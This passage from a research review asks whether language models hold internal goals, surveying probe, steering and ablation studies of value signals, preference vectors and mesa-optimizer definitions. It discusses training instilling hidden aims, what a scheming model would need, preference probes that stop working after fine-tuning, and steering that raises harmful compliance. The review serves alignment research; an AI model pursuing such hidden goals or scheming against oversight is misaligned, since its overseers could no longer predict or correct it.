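The probe is trained to predict the average reward on a prompt, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. A model could use this signal to judge how hard a problem is, but not to choose between two answers, so the signal still falls short of a goal. Choi and colleagues also didn't test whether the model uses it. One could test this by steering the activations along the probe's direction partway through a solution. If lowering the signal made the model abandon its current approach and try another, the signal would be working as an evaluation of that approach. If the model just became less fluent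 or gave up, it would be hard to tell whether the signal was an evaluation or a general estimate of difficulty.

### When there may be nothing separate to find

The remaining possibility is that training turned the critic's judgements into responses to particular situations, without leaving any evaluation in the actor. The CoinRun actor could be like this. "Run right, jump over gaps, avoid enemies" describes it about as well as "it wants to reach the far right", much as a simple rule describes the thermostat. One could test the actor on levels where it has to go left before it can get further right. Taking the detour would be some evidence that it has a destination, although a large enough set of habits could produce the same behaviour.

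A modest realist can accept that some policies are nothing but habits, but must then also accept that training a policy by reward is weak evidence that it has a goal. Reductionists can't treat a failed search for a goal as proof that there is none, because a probe finds only the quantities that someone thought to look for.

### Keeping the critic

Developers can also keep the critic after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) uses a critic from PPO training to guide a language model as it writes. The method is a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's, in which the language model proposes text and the critic scores unfinished texts. On four text-generation tasks, the resulting text did better on the study's measures of human preference than text from standard sampling.

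The improvement suggests that the actor hadn't fully learned the critic's standard during training, since otherwise the search would have found little to improve. Some of the gain may come from using more computation on each text, but that computation could help only if the critic's scores were informative.

If one person runs the actor alone and another runs the same actor with the critic and the search, only the second system is certain to contain an evaluation that affects what it writes. A realist can accept this by saying that the goal belongs to the whole system, as it seems to in AlphaZero. A reductionist would say that the second system just writes text that people like better. Neither answer helps predict what the actor will do alone. For a language model, that prediction requires looking at what its activations represent.

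## How language models represent their chance of success

The POISE probe predicted from a language model's activations how much reward the model would receive on a prompt, and older research had found something similar. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer many trivia questions 30 times each, then trained an added value head to predict the fraction of correct answers from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions closely matched its actual success rate. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the value head estimated an 18% chance of a correct answer. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers put an encyclopedia article containing the answer before the question, although the value head had been trained only on questions without such articles.

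The researchers updated the whole model while they trained the value head, so they showed that a model can learn to predict its own success. The original model may not have contained such a prediction, or may have contained one and done nothing with it. It helps to separate three claims:

1. An outsider can decode from the activations whether an answer will be right.
2. The model computes an estimate of its own success.
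3. The estimate affects what the model writes next.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the activations also describe the problem, and recognising that a problem is hard is enough to predict failure. The third claim, which a goal realist needs, doesn't follow from the second either, because a model could accurately represent its chance of success without ever using that information.

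### What correctness probes detect

Researchers usually rate these probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a linear probe to predict, before a model had written anything, whether its program would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone, so some of what predicts success can be found without examining the model's activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied a probe to the activations from the first 48 tokens of each answer, in cases where the model hadn't yet committed to an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a simple classifier given the same text. A fine-tuned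 language model predicted better from the text than the simple classifier did, and across different questions the probe didn't outperform every text-based classifier. The activations still carried some information about which of two answers to the same question was right.

Comparing answers to the same question is more informative because it removes the effect of the question's difficulty. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models that had just written solutions to maths problems, to predict whether the solutions were correct. On one small model the AUROC was 0.95. It was already 0.79 after the first step of a solution, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read the text of that step. Yet when asked to rate its confidence, the model gave its wrong solutions 4.55 out of 5, nearly as high as the 4.87 it gave its right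 ones. The model seems to have an estimate of its correctness that it doesn't report.

But the gap was much smaller when Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For the same small model it was 0.55 standard deviations, based on 18 problems. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a wrong solution gets a worse score than a right one about 65% of the time. For a larger model the gap was 0.13, which corresponds to about 54%. Much of the 0.95 therefore seems to come from telling hard problems from easy ones. The score can still be a genuine estimate of success, but it has the same limit as the POISE signal.

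### Value neurons and "dopamine" neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the individual activations that carry this information. They trained a probe much like a critic on the activations of a single layer, without changing the model. After each token, the probe predicts the reward for the whole answer, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training reduces the temporal-difference error, which is essentially the change in the prediction from one token to the next, since there is almost no discounting. At the end of the answer, the actual reward replaces the next prediction.

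To find out which activations the probe relied on, the researchers removed its inputs with the smallest weights until only 1% were left. The predictions hardly got worse. The researchers call the remaining activations value neurons. One of their models has 3,584 activations per token in each layer, so 1% is about 36.

At the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, these neurons predict success only moderately well. Their AUROC averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for predictions based on question length. By the end of the answer, the neurons' AUROC was mostly above 0.8 on another maths benchmark.

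The "dopamine" neurons are named after brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. To find them, Xu and colleagues stopped the model after each paragraph of a solution, had it finish the solution several times, and counted the successes. If 30% of the attempts succeed before a paragraph and 80% after it, the paragraph's temporal-difference error is about 0.5. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors, and again a small set of activations was enough. In the plotted examples, one such neuron peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. These examples may be clearer than most, since the correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged only 0.28 across the layers of one model.

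Their most dramatic result comes from an ablation. They set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero and tested the model on MATH500, a set of maths problems on which it normally scores 75.2%. They did the same with other groups of neurons, including some that a probe used to predict the next word and some that a standard pruning method ranks as important:

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Next-word neurons removed | "Important" neurons removed |
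|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The model clearly depends on these neurons, but perhaps not because they estimate success. Someone who lost all sense of how well they were doing would make worse decisions about when to check their work, but could still add. A fall to 1.2% looks more like damage to the ability to do maths at all.

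Xu and colleagues tried to rule out general damage to the model by comparing reasoning with factual recall. When they removed the value neurons in layer 2, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on school maths problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one factual recall test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

This helps, but factual answers are also much shorter than worked solutions. If the ablation spoiled 1% of steps of every kind, a 70-step solution would have no spoiled steps only about half the time (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49). That alone would reduce MATH500 accuracy from 75.2% to about 37%, while a one-step answer would be spoiled only 1% of the time. A fairer comparison would include a long task that needs little reasoning, such as copying out a passage.

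The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on different samples of the model's answers might identify different neurons. The chosen neurons might also overlap with the few unusually large activations found in many language models, and removing those could hurt performance regardless of what they represent. Further controls make the second explanation less likely. Removing four other groups of unusual activations or weights from layer 2 lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 points, while removing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2.

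Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created the value neurons. When Xu and colleagues repeated the search in the model theirs was derived from, the overlap was equivalent to about 16 of the 36 neurons, compared with less than one expected by chance.

### The value axis

If a model uses an estimate of its success, raising the estimate should make it persist, and lowering it should make it reconsider. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) tested this by steering in *The Value Axis*. They first used guessing games to build a direction in the activations that tracks how well an attempt is going.

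The researchers had Claude write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. After each attempt the player receives +1 or −1. Eventually the player figures out the rule and satisfies it on the first attempt in every later paragraph. They fed these conversations to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and recorded its activations in the first paragraph after the player figures out the rule. If the rule is to include a dash and that paragraph is "The shop was shut – so we walked home", the attempt hasn't yet succeeded at "shut" but has succeeded by "so". The value axis is the average activation after the rule is met minus the average before.

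The axis distinguished the words after the dash from those before it with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules that were not used to build it. However, a direction that tracked only position could also pass this test, because the words after the dash come later in the paragraph under both the new rules and the old ones.

Results on other tasks are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues had the model solve competition maths problems, then asked it whether its answers were correct. The value reading was higher on "yes" than on "no", and this reversed when they asked whether the answers were incorrect. Within solutions, the reading dropped sharply just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Solutions with such backtracking also had lower readings on average than those without it, even when compared at the same distance from the start.

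The results on code are more ambiguous. For 225 programming problems, the researchers compared correct programs with corrupted versions, and the axis usually gave the correct ones higher readings. But one corruption only shortened the variable names to single letters, which doesn't affect correctness. The axis separated these programs from the originals more clearly than it separated working programs from buggy ones, so it seems to respond partly to how normal the code looks.

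Steering had these effects:

| Behaviour | Raising the value | Lowering the value |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that its answer will be right | More often | Less often |
| Backtracking in maths solutions | Less often | More often |
| Comments and other explanation in code | Less | More |

This is better evidence than the ablation that the model uses its estimate of success, because its behaviour changed as one would expect if that estimate rose or fell. One other explanation is that the axis represents a confident or hesitant writing style learned from human text, and that backtracking and long comments are part of the hesitant style.

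To rule this out, researchers could lower the value of one approach without changing that of another, and see whether the model switches to the other. Jiang and colleagues steered every token, so they changed the model's confidence in everything at once. They also studied mainly one model. Building the axis another way might give a somewhat different direction.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found a similar direction by another method. They used reinforcement learning to train several models in a maze designed to have no good or bad associations, then compared activations on rewarded and punished paths. Steering towards punishment produced refusals, uncertainty and excessive backtracking on unrelated tasks, even in models that had never trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training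 used an existing estimate of how well or badly things are going relative to the system's goals.

### Signals that go unused

Yuan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the signal that their probe found, which they call "diagnostic, not causal". They tried four ways of using it to improve a model's maths:

- Removing the error direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most four points, and a strong push lowered the smaller model's accuracy by six.
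- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave the smaller model 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.
- Asking the model to try again didn't help. Even when the researchers asked only about answers that were actually wrong, accuracy rose by just one point.
- Mixing in activations from a correct solution usually made things worse. An equal mix reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero.

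The second result is consistent with the small gap between right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The fourth is weak evidence about the error signal because the mixture disrupted the model's output altogether.

More importantly, all four tests measure whether the answers improved, and an estimate of success can affect behaviour without improving them. Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. A patient might still see a doctor because of the reading. Similarly, a low estimate could make a model backtrack or express doubt, but neither would help if the model couldn't solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues measured whether models changed course, not whether they were accurate, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

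Other studies support the idea that much of the information about correctness has no effect on models' answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), researchers removed a set of directions that carried information about correctness across different models. This changed only 1.5% of the models' predictions, or 5.5% on problems that most of the models got right. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that many attention heads encode correctness, but only a few affect the answer when their activations are altered. A probe can therefore easily find a copy of the information that the model doesn't use.

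Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found that Gemma 3 27B has some copies of its estimated chance of success that it uses and others that it doesn't. They asked the model trivia questions, showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and then let it answer again. The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

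The model's activations at the line break just after an answer predicted whether it would accept that answer. These activations can't depend on the later request to check the answer, because information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. To test whether the model uses them, the researchers first scrambled its internal record of the answer, which cut its score for telling right answers from wrong ones from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means no ability. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in one layer, brought the score back up to 0.89. Restoring the next token's activations had no effect, although a probe could read much the same information from them.

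The model also keeps this evaluation outside the line break. Removing the line break's activations had no effect by itself, but it worsened the results when the researchers also removed those of the answer's last token. Sen Sharma and colleagues had the same difficulty with their 122 attention heads.

The third claim therefore holds for this model, at least when it is prompted to check its work. The evaluation comes too late to change the answer being evaluated. A model that reasons at length has more chances to use such an evaluation, because it chooses what to do next after each intermediate result. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to backtrack in response to this kind of signal.

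### Training can connect a signal to behaviour

Some evidence suggests that training can make a model use a signal it already had. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model made from it. They ran the original Llama on the reasoning model's solutions and averaged its activations around the start of the sentence before each backtracking event. They subtracted its average activations over the full solutions to get a steering direction.

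Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it write words like "wait" much more often, but adding it to the original Llama did not, even though the direction came from Llama's own activations. Training seems to have connected a signal already present in Llama to a new behaviour.

The signal is often strong when the reasoning model doesn't backtrack and sometimes absent when it does, so Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several triggers for backtracking. It may not be an estimate of success. They also studied only one reasoning model.

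In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles and built a correctness probe with an AUROC of 0.98. Steering along the probe's direction changed accuracy no more than steering in a random direction. They then trained the model further with the probe's score as its reward. Accuracy fell by 25 points as the model learned to write text that scored highly on the probe. Afterwards, steering along the same direction gave accuracy 8 points higher than random steering. The original steering test used only 97 partial solutions, so a larger test is needed to confirm a difference of that size, but the result fits the idea that training can make a model use a signal it did not use before.

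If so, a probe result from one version of a model may not hold for the next. An estimate that has no influence today could start to have some when developers train the model to reason for longer, even if a probe can read it no better than before.

### A goal or a monitor

The value axis seems to meet the condition that the lectern and the urn failed, because it is an evaluation inside the system that affects what the system does. But it contains little information about what counts as success. In the guessing games, the hidden rule differed from one conversation to the next, and the same direction tracked success under every rule.

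We can write a value function that covers many goals as V(s, g), where s is the current state and g is the goal. AlphaZero's training fixed g, so its v is always about winning at chess. For a language model, the prompt usually supplies g, and the value axis represents only the resulting estimate. Knowing that a room is 3 degrees away from a thermostat's setting doesn't tell you the setting. Similarly, someone who finds a value axis in an unfamiliar model can learn how well its work seems to be going, but not what goal it is working toward.

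A goal realist could reply that the estimate and the prompt together make up a goal that lasts as long as the task. That seems fair, and it matches how AlphaZero's value head, scoring rule and search combine to pursue wins. But such a goal comes from whoever wrote the prompt, so it wouldn't support the fear that training has given the model a hidden aim of its own.

A realist might also say that the model has one permanent goal, to succeed at whatever it is doing. If so, it should prefer options that it associates with success. Jiang and colleagues tested something close to this. They asked the model to pick an item from a list and steered the value reading of one option up or down where it appeared in the user's message. Raising the reading didn't make the model choose that option more often. The model chose it about 38% of the time without steering and less often with strong steering in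 either direction.

A different direction, the "boundary axis", did affect the choice. The researchers built it by comparing the paragraph in which the player first satisfied the rule with the next one, written after the first +1. Raising an option along this axis increased how often the model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%. The researchers suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is in general, while the value axis represents the model's confidence in its own current course. If so, the boundary axis is closer to what other researchers call a preference vector.

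Training can still shift the value axis. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick one particular word from any list that contained it. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. Before training, the target word had the highest value reading on the list in 21% of trials, which is about chance. After training, it had the highest reading in 36.2% of trials, measured on the word as the model's own reply. Readings of the same words in the user's message barely changed.

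The trained models picked their word 88% of the time, so in at least half of the trials a model picked its word although another option had a higher value reading. The ranking on the value axis did not determine the choice in those trials. The higher reading more likely results from the training, since the model has just done what earned approval.

When asked to use their preferred word in a program's names, these models wrote fewer comments, as they do when steered towards high value. Models that had learned to avoid a word wrote more comments when they had to use it. So training can have a lasting effect on a model's estimate of its chance of success that is unrelated to the task in the prompt.

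Overall, the value axis looks more like a monitor than a goal, but a goal that the model carries from one task to another might still show up in its readings. To look for one, researchers could measure the same two paragraphs under opposite instructions. With invented readings, the results might be:

| Instruction | Paragraph with a dash | Paragraph without a dash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
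| Include a dash | 0.7 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| Avoid dashes | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

If the model's standard came entirely from the prompt, the two differences would be equal and opposite. They average +0.2, so the model slightly prefers dashes regardless of the instruction, which moves the difference by 0.4 either way. Researchers could run the same test with honest and dishonest answers, where a preference would matter more.

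Real conversations hint at such a standing influence. Jiang and colleagues measured the value axis on more than 50,000 prompts from a public chatbot site, just before the model began to reply. Readings were highest for requests to extract data in a fixed format and among the lowest for questions such as whether Taiwan is part of China. The version without assistant training showed no such pattern. Assistant training may have given the model something like an aversion to political questions, or only left it unsure what would count as a good reply. Opposite instructions could help distinguish these explanations too. If the reading stayed low even when the prompt spelled out exactly what a good reply must contain, an aversion would be more likely.

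## How language models represent what they prefer

Raising an option's reading on the value axis didn't make a model choose that option, so if a language model represents what it prefers, it probably does so somewhere else. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation. They call a representation evaluative if it concerns how favourable something is to the model in its current context, such as an ice cream being good, and descriptive if it concerns some other property, such as the ice cream being cold.

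The two are easy to confuse. If a model dislikes requests for advice on bribery, a probe trained to predict its dislikes may only be detecting the topic of bribery. Gilg and colleagues therefore set three tests for an evaluative representation:

1. Scores read from it match the model's choices, even on unfamiliar topics and in new situations.
2. If the model comes to like a task more or less, that task's score rises or falls too.
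3. Steering the activations in its direction alters which option the model picks.

A bribery detector might pass the first test on familiar topics, but it would fail the second.

### Fitting utilities to choices

All three tests need a measure of what the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues took theirs from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They then gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the choices as well as possible:

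P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If both variances are 1, a gap of 1 between the averages means the model picks x 76% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 98%.

One can fit utilities to any set of choices, but they fit well only if the choices are consistent. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that larger models were more consistent. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in under 1% of triples, whereas random choices would produce such cycles in a quarter of them. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the larger models' activations. In small scenarios where one state leads to another, the larger models' utilities were close to a value function for some reward on the final states, so these models seem to value some states as means to an end.

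This is good evidence that a single ranking describes the choices large models make when asked. Researchers dispute what the ranking means. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale, and it also favoured some countries. When they added a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

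GPT-4o's neutral answers don't prove that it is indifferent, since training may have taught it to answer such questions neutrally. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. They could also detect indifference by presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders. A model with no preference often picks "A" whichever outcome is listed first, so averaging over both orders gives 50%. Still, a preference that disappears when the model can decline to choose may be weak.

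Exchange rates can make a weak preference look strong. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives in a country as a ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((gap in b)/a). A rate of 10 to 1 could come from a gap of 1.15 with a at 0.5, or a gap of only 0.23 with a at 0.1. If each utility has a variance of 1, the model would choose the favoured country for equal numbers of lives 79% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second. The preference in the second case is slight, but the rate is still 10 to 1 because utility rises so slowly with the number of lives.

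### The preference vector

Gilg and colleagues studied preferences between tasks instead of imagined outcomes. They showed two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and had each model choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real chatbot requests, maths problems and harmful requests. From these choices, they fitted a utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations at the end of the user's message. The probe's weights form a direction that they call the preference vector.

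| Result | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Same, on topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Task ranked first of 50 after a matching change of persona | 36 of 40 | 26 of 28 |
| Change in choices from steering | 94 points | 6 points |

To see how much of the first probe's accuracy came from information about what the tasks were, the researchers trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into numbers representing its content. This probe predicted the utilities less accurately for both models, and the gap was larger on topics left out of training. This is some evidence that the first probe detected more than the content of the tasks, but the models' activations might also contain descriptive information that the encoder misses.

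The second test is more convincing because it keeps the task the same. When the researchers told the model in the prompt that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks changed. Across many such prompts, the changes in score correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. They also told the model that it loved cheese but found maths tedious, and then offered it a maths problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't specify which preference should take priority, but the probe's scores still tracked the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88 across prompts of this kind. For the third row of the table, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from being fascinated by talks on AI to finding them dull. The probe's score usually changed most for the task that matched the new sentence.

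To test steering, the researchers added the vector to the activations over one task's words and subtracted it over the other's. When the vector was 6% of the activations' typical size, Gemma's probability of choosing a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task had the vector added and which had it subtracted. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

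Qwen passed the first two tests but not the third. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, but steering hardly changed Qwen's choices, even at much greater strengths. The steering test was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also uses only part of its network to process each word, which may make it less responsive to this kind of steering. So far, the evidence that the vector affects choices comes from Gemma.

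The vector can be used to control the model's choices, but even in Gemma, it isn't the only representation of the model's preferences. When the researchers removed the direction completely, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Several other directions also predicted the utilities on familiar topics, so the model can probably choose without this one.

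In another experiment, the researchers gave Gemma the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run to the other. In one set of tests, this reversed the choice 84% of the time. The choice still reversed 31% of the time when the second run contained two unrelated tasks, so the copied activations seem to encode both the preferred task and its position. Copying worked mainly in layers 25 to 34, whereas steering the tasks themselves worked in layers 17 to 26. This tentatively suggests that Gemma evaluates each task in earlier layers and records its choice in later ones.

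### Other personas

Language models can play characters with very different preferences. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play six of them, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. The preference vector seems to record more than what the default assistant likes. Kross's utilities have a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the probe's predictions from Gemma's activations as Kross had a correlation of +0.24 with his utilities. That correlation is weak, but the same pattern held for all 42 ways of training a probe on one persona and testing it on another.

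The researchers also had the probe score 500 harmful replies and 500 harmless ones on the same topics. For the default assistant, the harmless replies scored 4.52 higher on average. For Kross, the harmful ones scored 1.15 higher. The text-encoder probe scored the harmless replies higher in both cases. The reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the model's own reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message, the gap only shrank.

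Steering along the assistant's vector moved the six personas' average probability of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%. Steering towards a harmless task made Kross choose it against his instructions, which suggests that the vector does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. In open-ended conversation, steering in the positive direction made Kross's answers more evil but didn't make the default assistant's answers evil.

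Personas therefore seem to share at least part of the evaluation mechanism, while the standard comes from the context. In the notation V(s, g), the persona supplies much of g. A goal realist can say that Gemma contains an internal evaluation that helps to explain its choices. But as with the value axis, finding the vector doesn't reveal the standard, and a prompt can change that standard.

The persona prompt is a little like Carlsmith's "goal slot", since changing it directs much of the same machinery toward a different goal. But a user who writes the prompt knows what goal it sets. The default assistant's preferences are a better candidate for a goal that the model carries between conversations. The assistant has a stable ranking of tasks without any persona prompt, so the standard it uses to rank them must come from training.

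Further training can also change how a model represents its preferences. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the probes for the original and the sadist barely predicted each other's preferences (correlations of −0.10 and +0.05). But in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for the ordinary assistant also worked on characters that other researchers had created by fine-tuning. A safety team therefore can't assume that a preference probe will keep working after further training, which is when a new and unwanted goal might appear.

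### One axis for good and true

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a broader direction, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to represent both what is good and what is true. They had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and found the direction along which its activations varied most. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's decisions, and steering along it changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be. When the model judged simple facts about alphabetical order, its activations fell along almost the same scale.

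Steering along the axis could also corrupt the model's reasoning. When the researchers steered the model toward agreeing that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it argued that i comes before h. They found similar effects in all eight models they tested.

If a model represented good and true in the same way, its goals would be hard to distinguish from its beliefs. But most of these tasks ask the model to agree or disagree with something, so the axis may mainly represent agreement. In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than the facts. Testing true statements about terrible events and false statements about wonderful ones could separate good from true.

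The preference vector may partly reflect agreement too, since it scores true statements well above false ones. However, agreement doesn't easily explain why the vector tracks a taste for cheese or a choice between two tasks. The vector is therefore better evidence of a preference than the judgment axis.

### From choosing to pursuing

Choosing between two descriptions is still a long way from working to bring something about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The test resembles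 outcome devaluation, except that it swaps the outcome instead of spoiling it. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promises:

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

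The first result is no better than chance. Even a promise to save 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than no promise. A plea for effort made a large difference, so the models could produce better work and the judges could detect it.

A goal realist could reply that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. Also, three of the four kinds of outcome involved saving lives, so even the less preferred outcomes were often good. The models did worse work when the outcome was harmful, which suggests that consequences can matter, though the models may only have been reluctant to help with anything harmful. These replies have some force, but they don't explain why the models worked no better for a very good outcome than for none.

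Other studies give mixed evidence on whether preferences motivate models. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that earns a donation depends on who receives the money, as one would expect if preferences motivated them. Zhou and Ackerman describe earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when asked about their preferences than when playing strategic games.

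The objection is weaker against Gilg and colleagues, because their models went on to do the tasks they chose. Steering along the preference vector also affected more than these choices, raising Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. But the task preferences are about what to do now, and someone can prefer gardening to accounting without having plans for the garden. A schemer needs preferences about later outcomes that are strong enough to affect its present work.

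Researchers could look for such preferences by combining the two experiments. They could steer Gemma along the preference vector only on the words that describe the sponsor's donation, then check whether it writes a better essay. If it did, the evaluation that guides its choice of tasks could also motivate it to work towards an outcome. If steering changed which donation Gemma said it preferred but not the quality of its essay, the vector would seem to represent something closer to a taste than a goal.

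## Whether a represented goal requires search

Gemma's preference vector helps determine which of two tasks it carries out, but the user supplies both tasks. Gemma doesn't have to generate options, predict where each would lead and choose the best. On a strict view, a goal is something a system uses to search, so Gemma has preferences but no goals. More permissive views require only that a system predict outcomes, or only that some internal standard guide what it does.

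### Three views of what a goal needs

The search view starts from a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer, and its mesa-objective is the objective it uses to choose between options.

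One premise of the argument that goals require search is that being an optimizer depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer was optimizing anything. Another premise, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as an assumption, is that a system that computes its actions from an objective will keep pursuing that objective in new situations. They say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives, so they don't defend the claim that every goal requires search.

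On the prediction view, a system has a goal if it consistently chooses what to do by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call those outcomes internally represented goals. Their example is PlaNet, one of the programs that failed to adapt when a reward changed. PlaNet learns three models. One estimates the current state from images, one predicts how an action changes the state, and one predicts the reward in each state. To choose an action, PlaNet does the following:

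1. It starts with a probability distribution over sequences of actions for the next several steps.
2. It draws many sequences and predicts where each one leads.
3. It adds up the predicted rewards along each sequence.
4. It shifts the distribution towards the best sequences and repeats the process.

PlaNet searches, so it also has a goal under the view that goals require search. The views differ on networks without separate parts like PlaNet's. Ngo and colleagues think a single network could plan towards goals if its weights and activations implicitly represented outcomes, predictions and plans. They also think PlaNet has goals only if its reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes. If that model were biased, improving PlaNet's predictions of the effects of its actions could make matters worse, because PlaNet would pursue the wrong outcome more competently.

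The guidance view does not require prediction either. An internal standard counts as a goal if it guides behaviour, as a thermostat's setpoint does. Ngo later explored a similar view in *On Goal-Models* (2026), where he suggests that a goal is a model of how an agent wants the world to be, and that the agent brings the world closer to this model by correcting its course. An architect with an ideal cathedral in mind may know which change would bring the building closer to it, without being able to say whether a 60% chance of one cathedral is better than a 40% chance of another.

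### Selection and control

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to the definition of a mesa-optimizer. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and keep the best, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets one path through the world, and every step matters. A heat-seeking missile is a control process because it can't fly ten routes and keep the best. A chess program does both, since it plays one real game and chooses its moves by selecting among many imagined games.

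The definition of a mesa-optimizer covers selection and excludes control. Demski doubts that this is the right boundary, because systems seem to become agent-like before they start to search.

Suppose a missile flies at 500 metres per second, and its target is 1,000 metres ahead, moving sideways at 100 metres per second. They meet after t seconds if

(500t)² = 1000² + (100t)²

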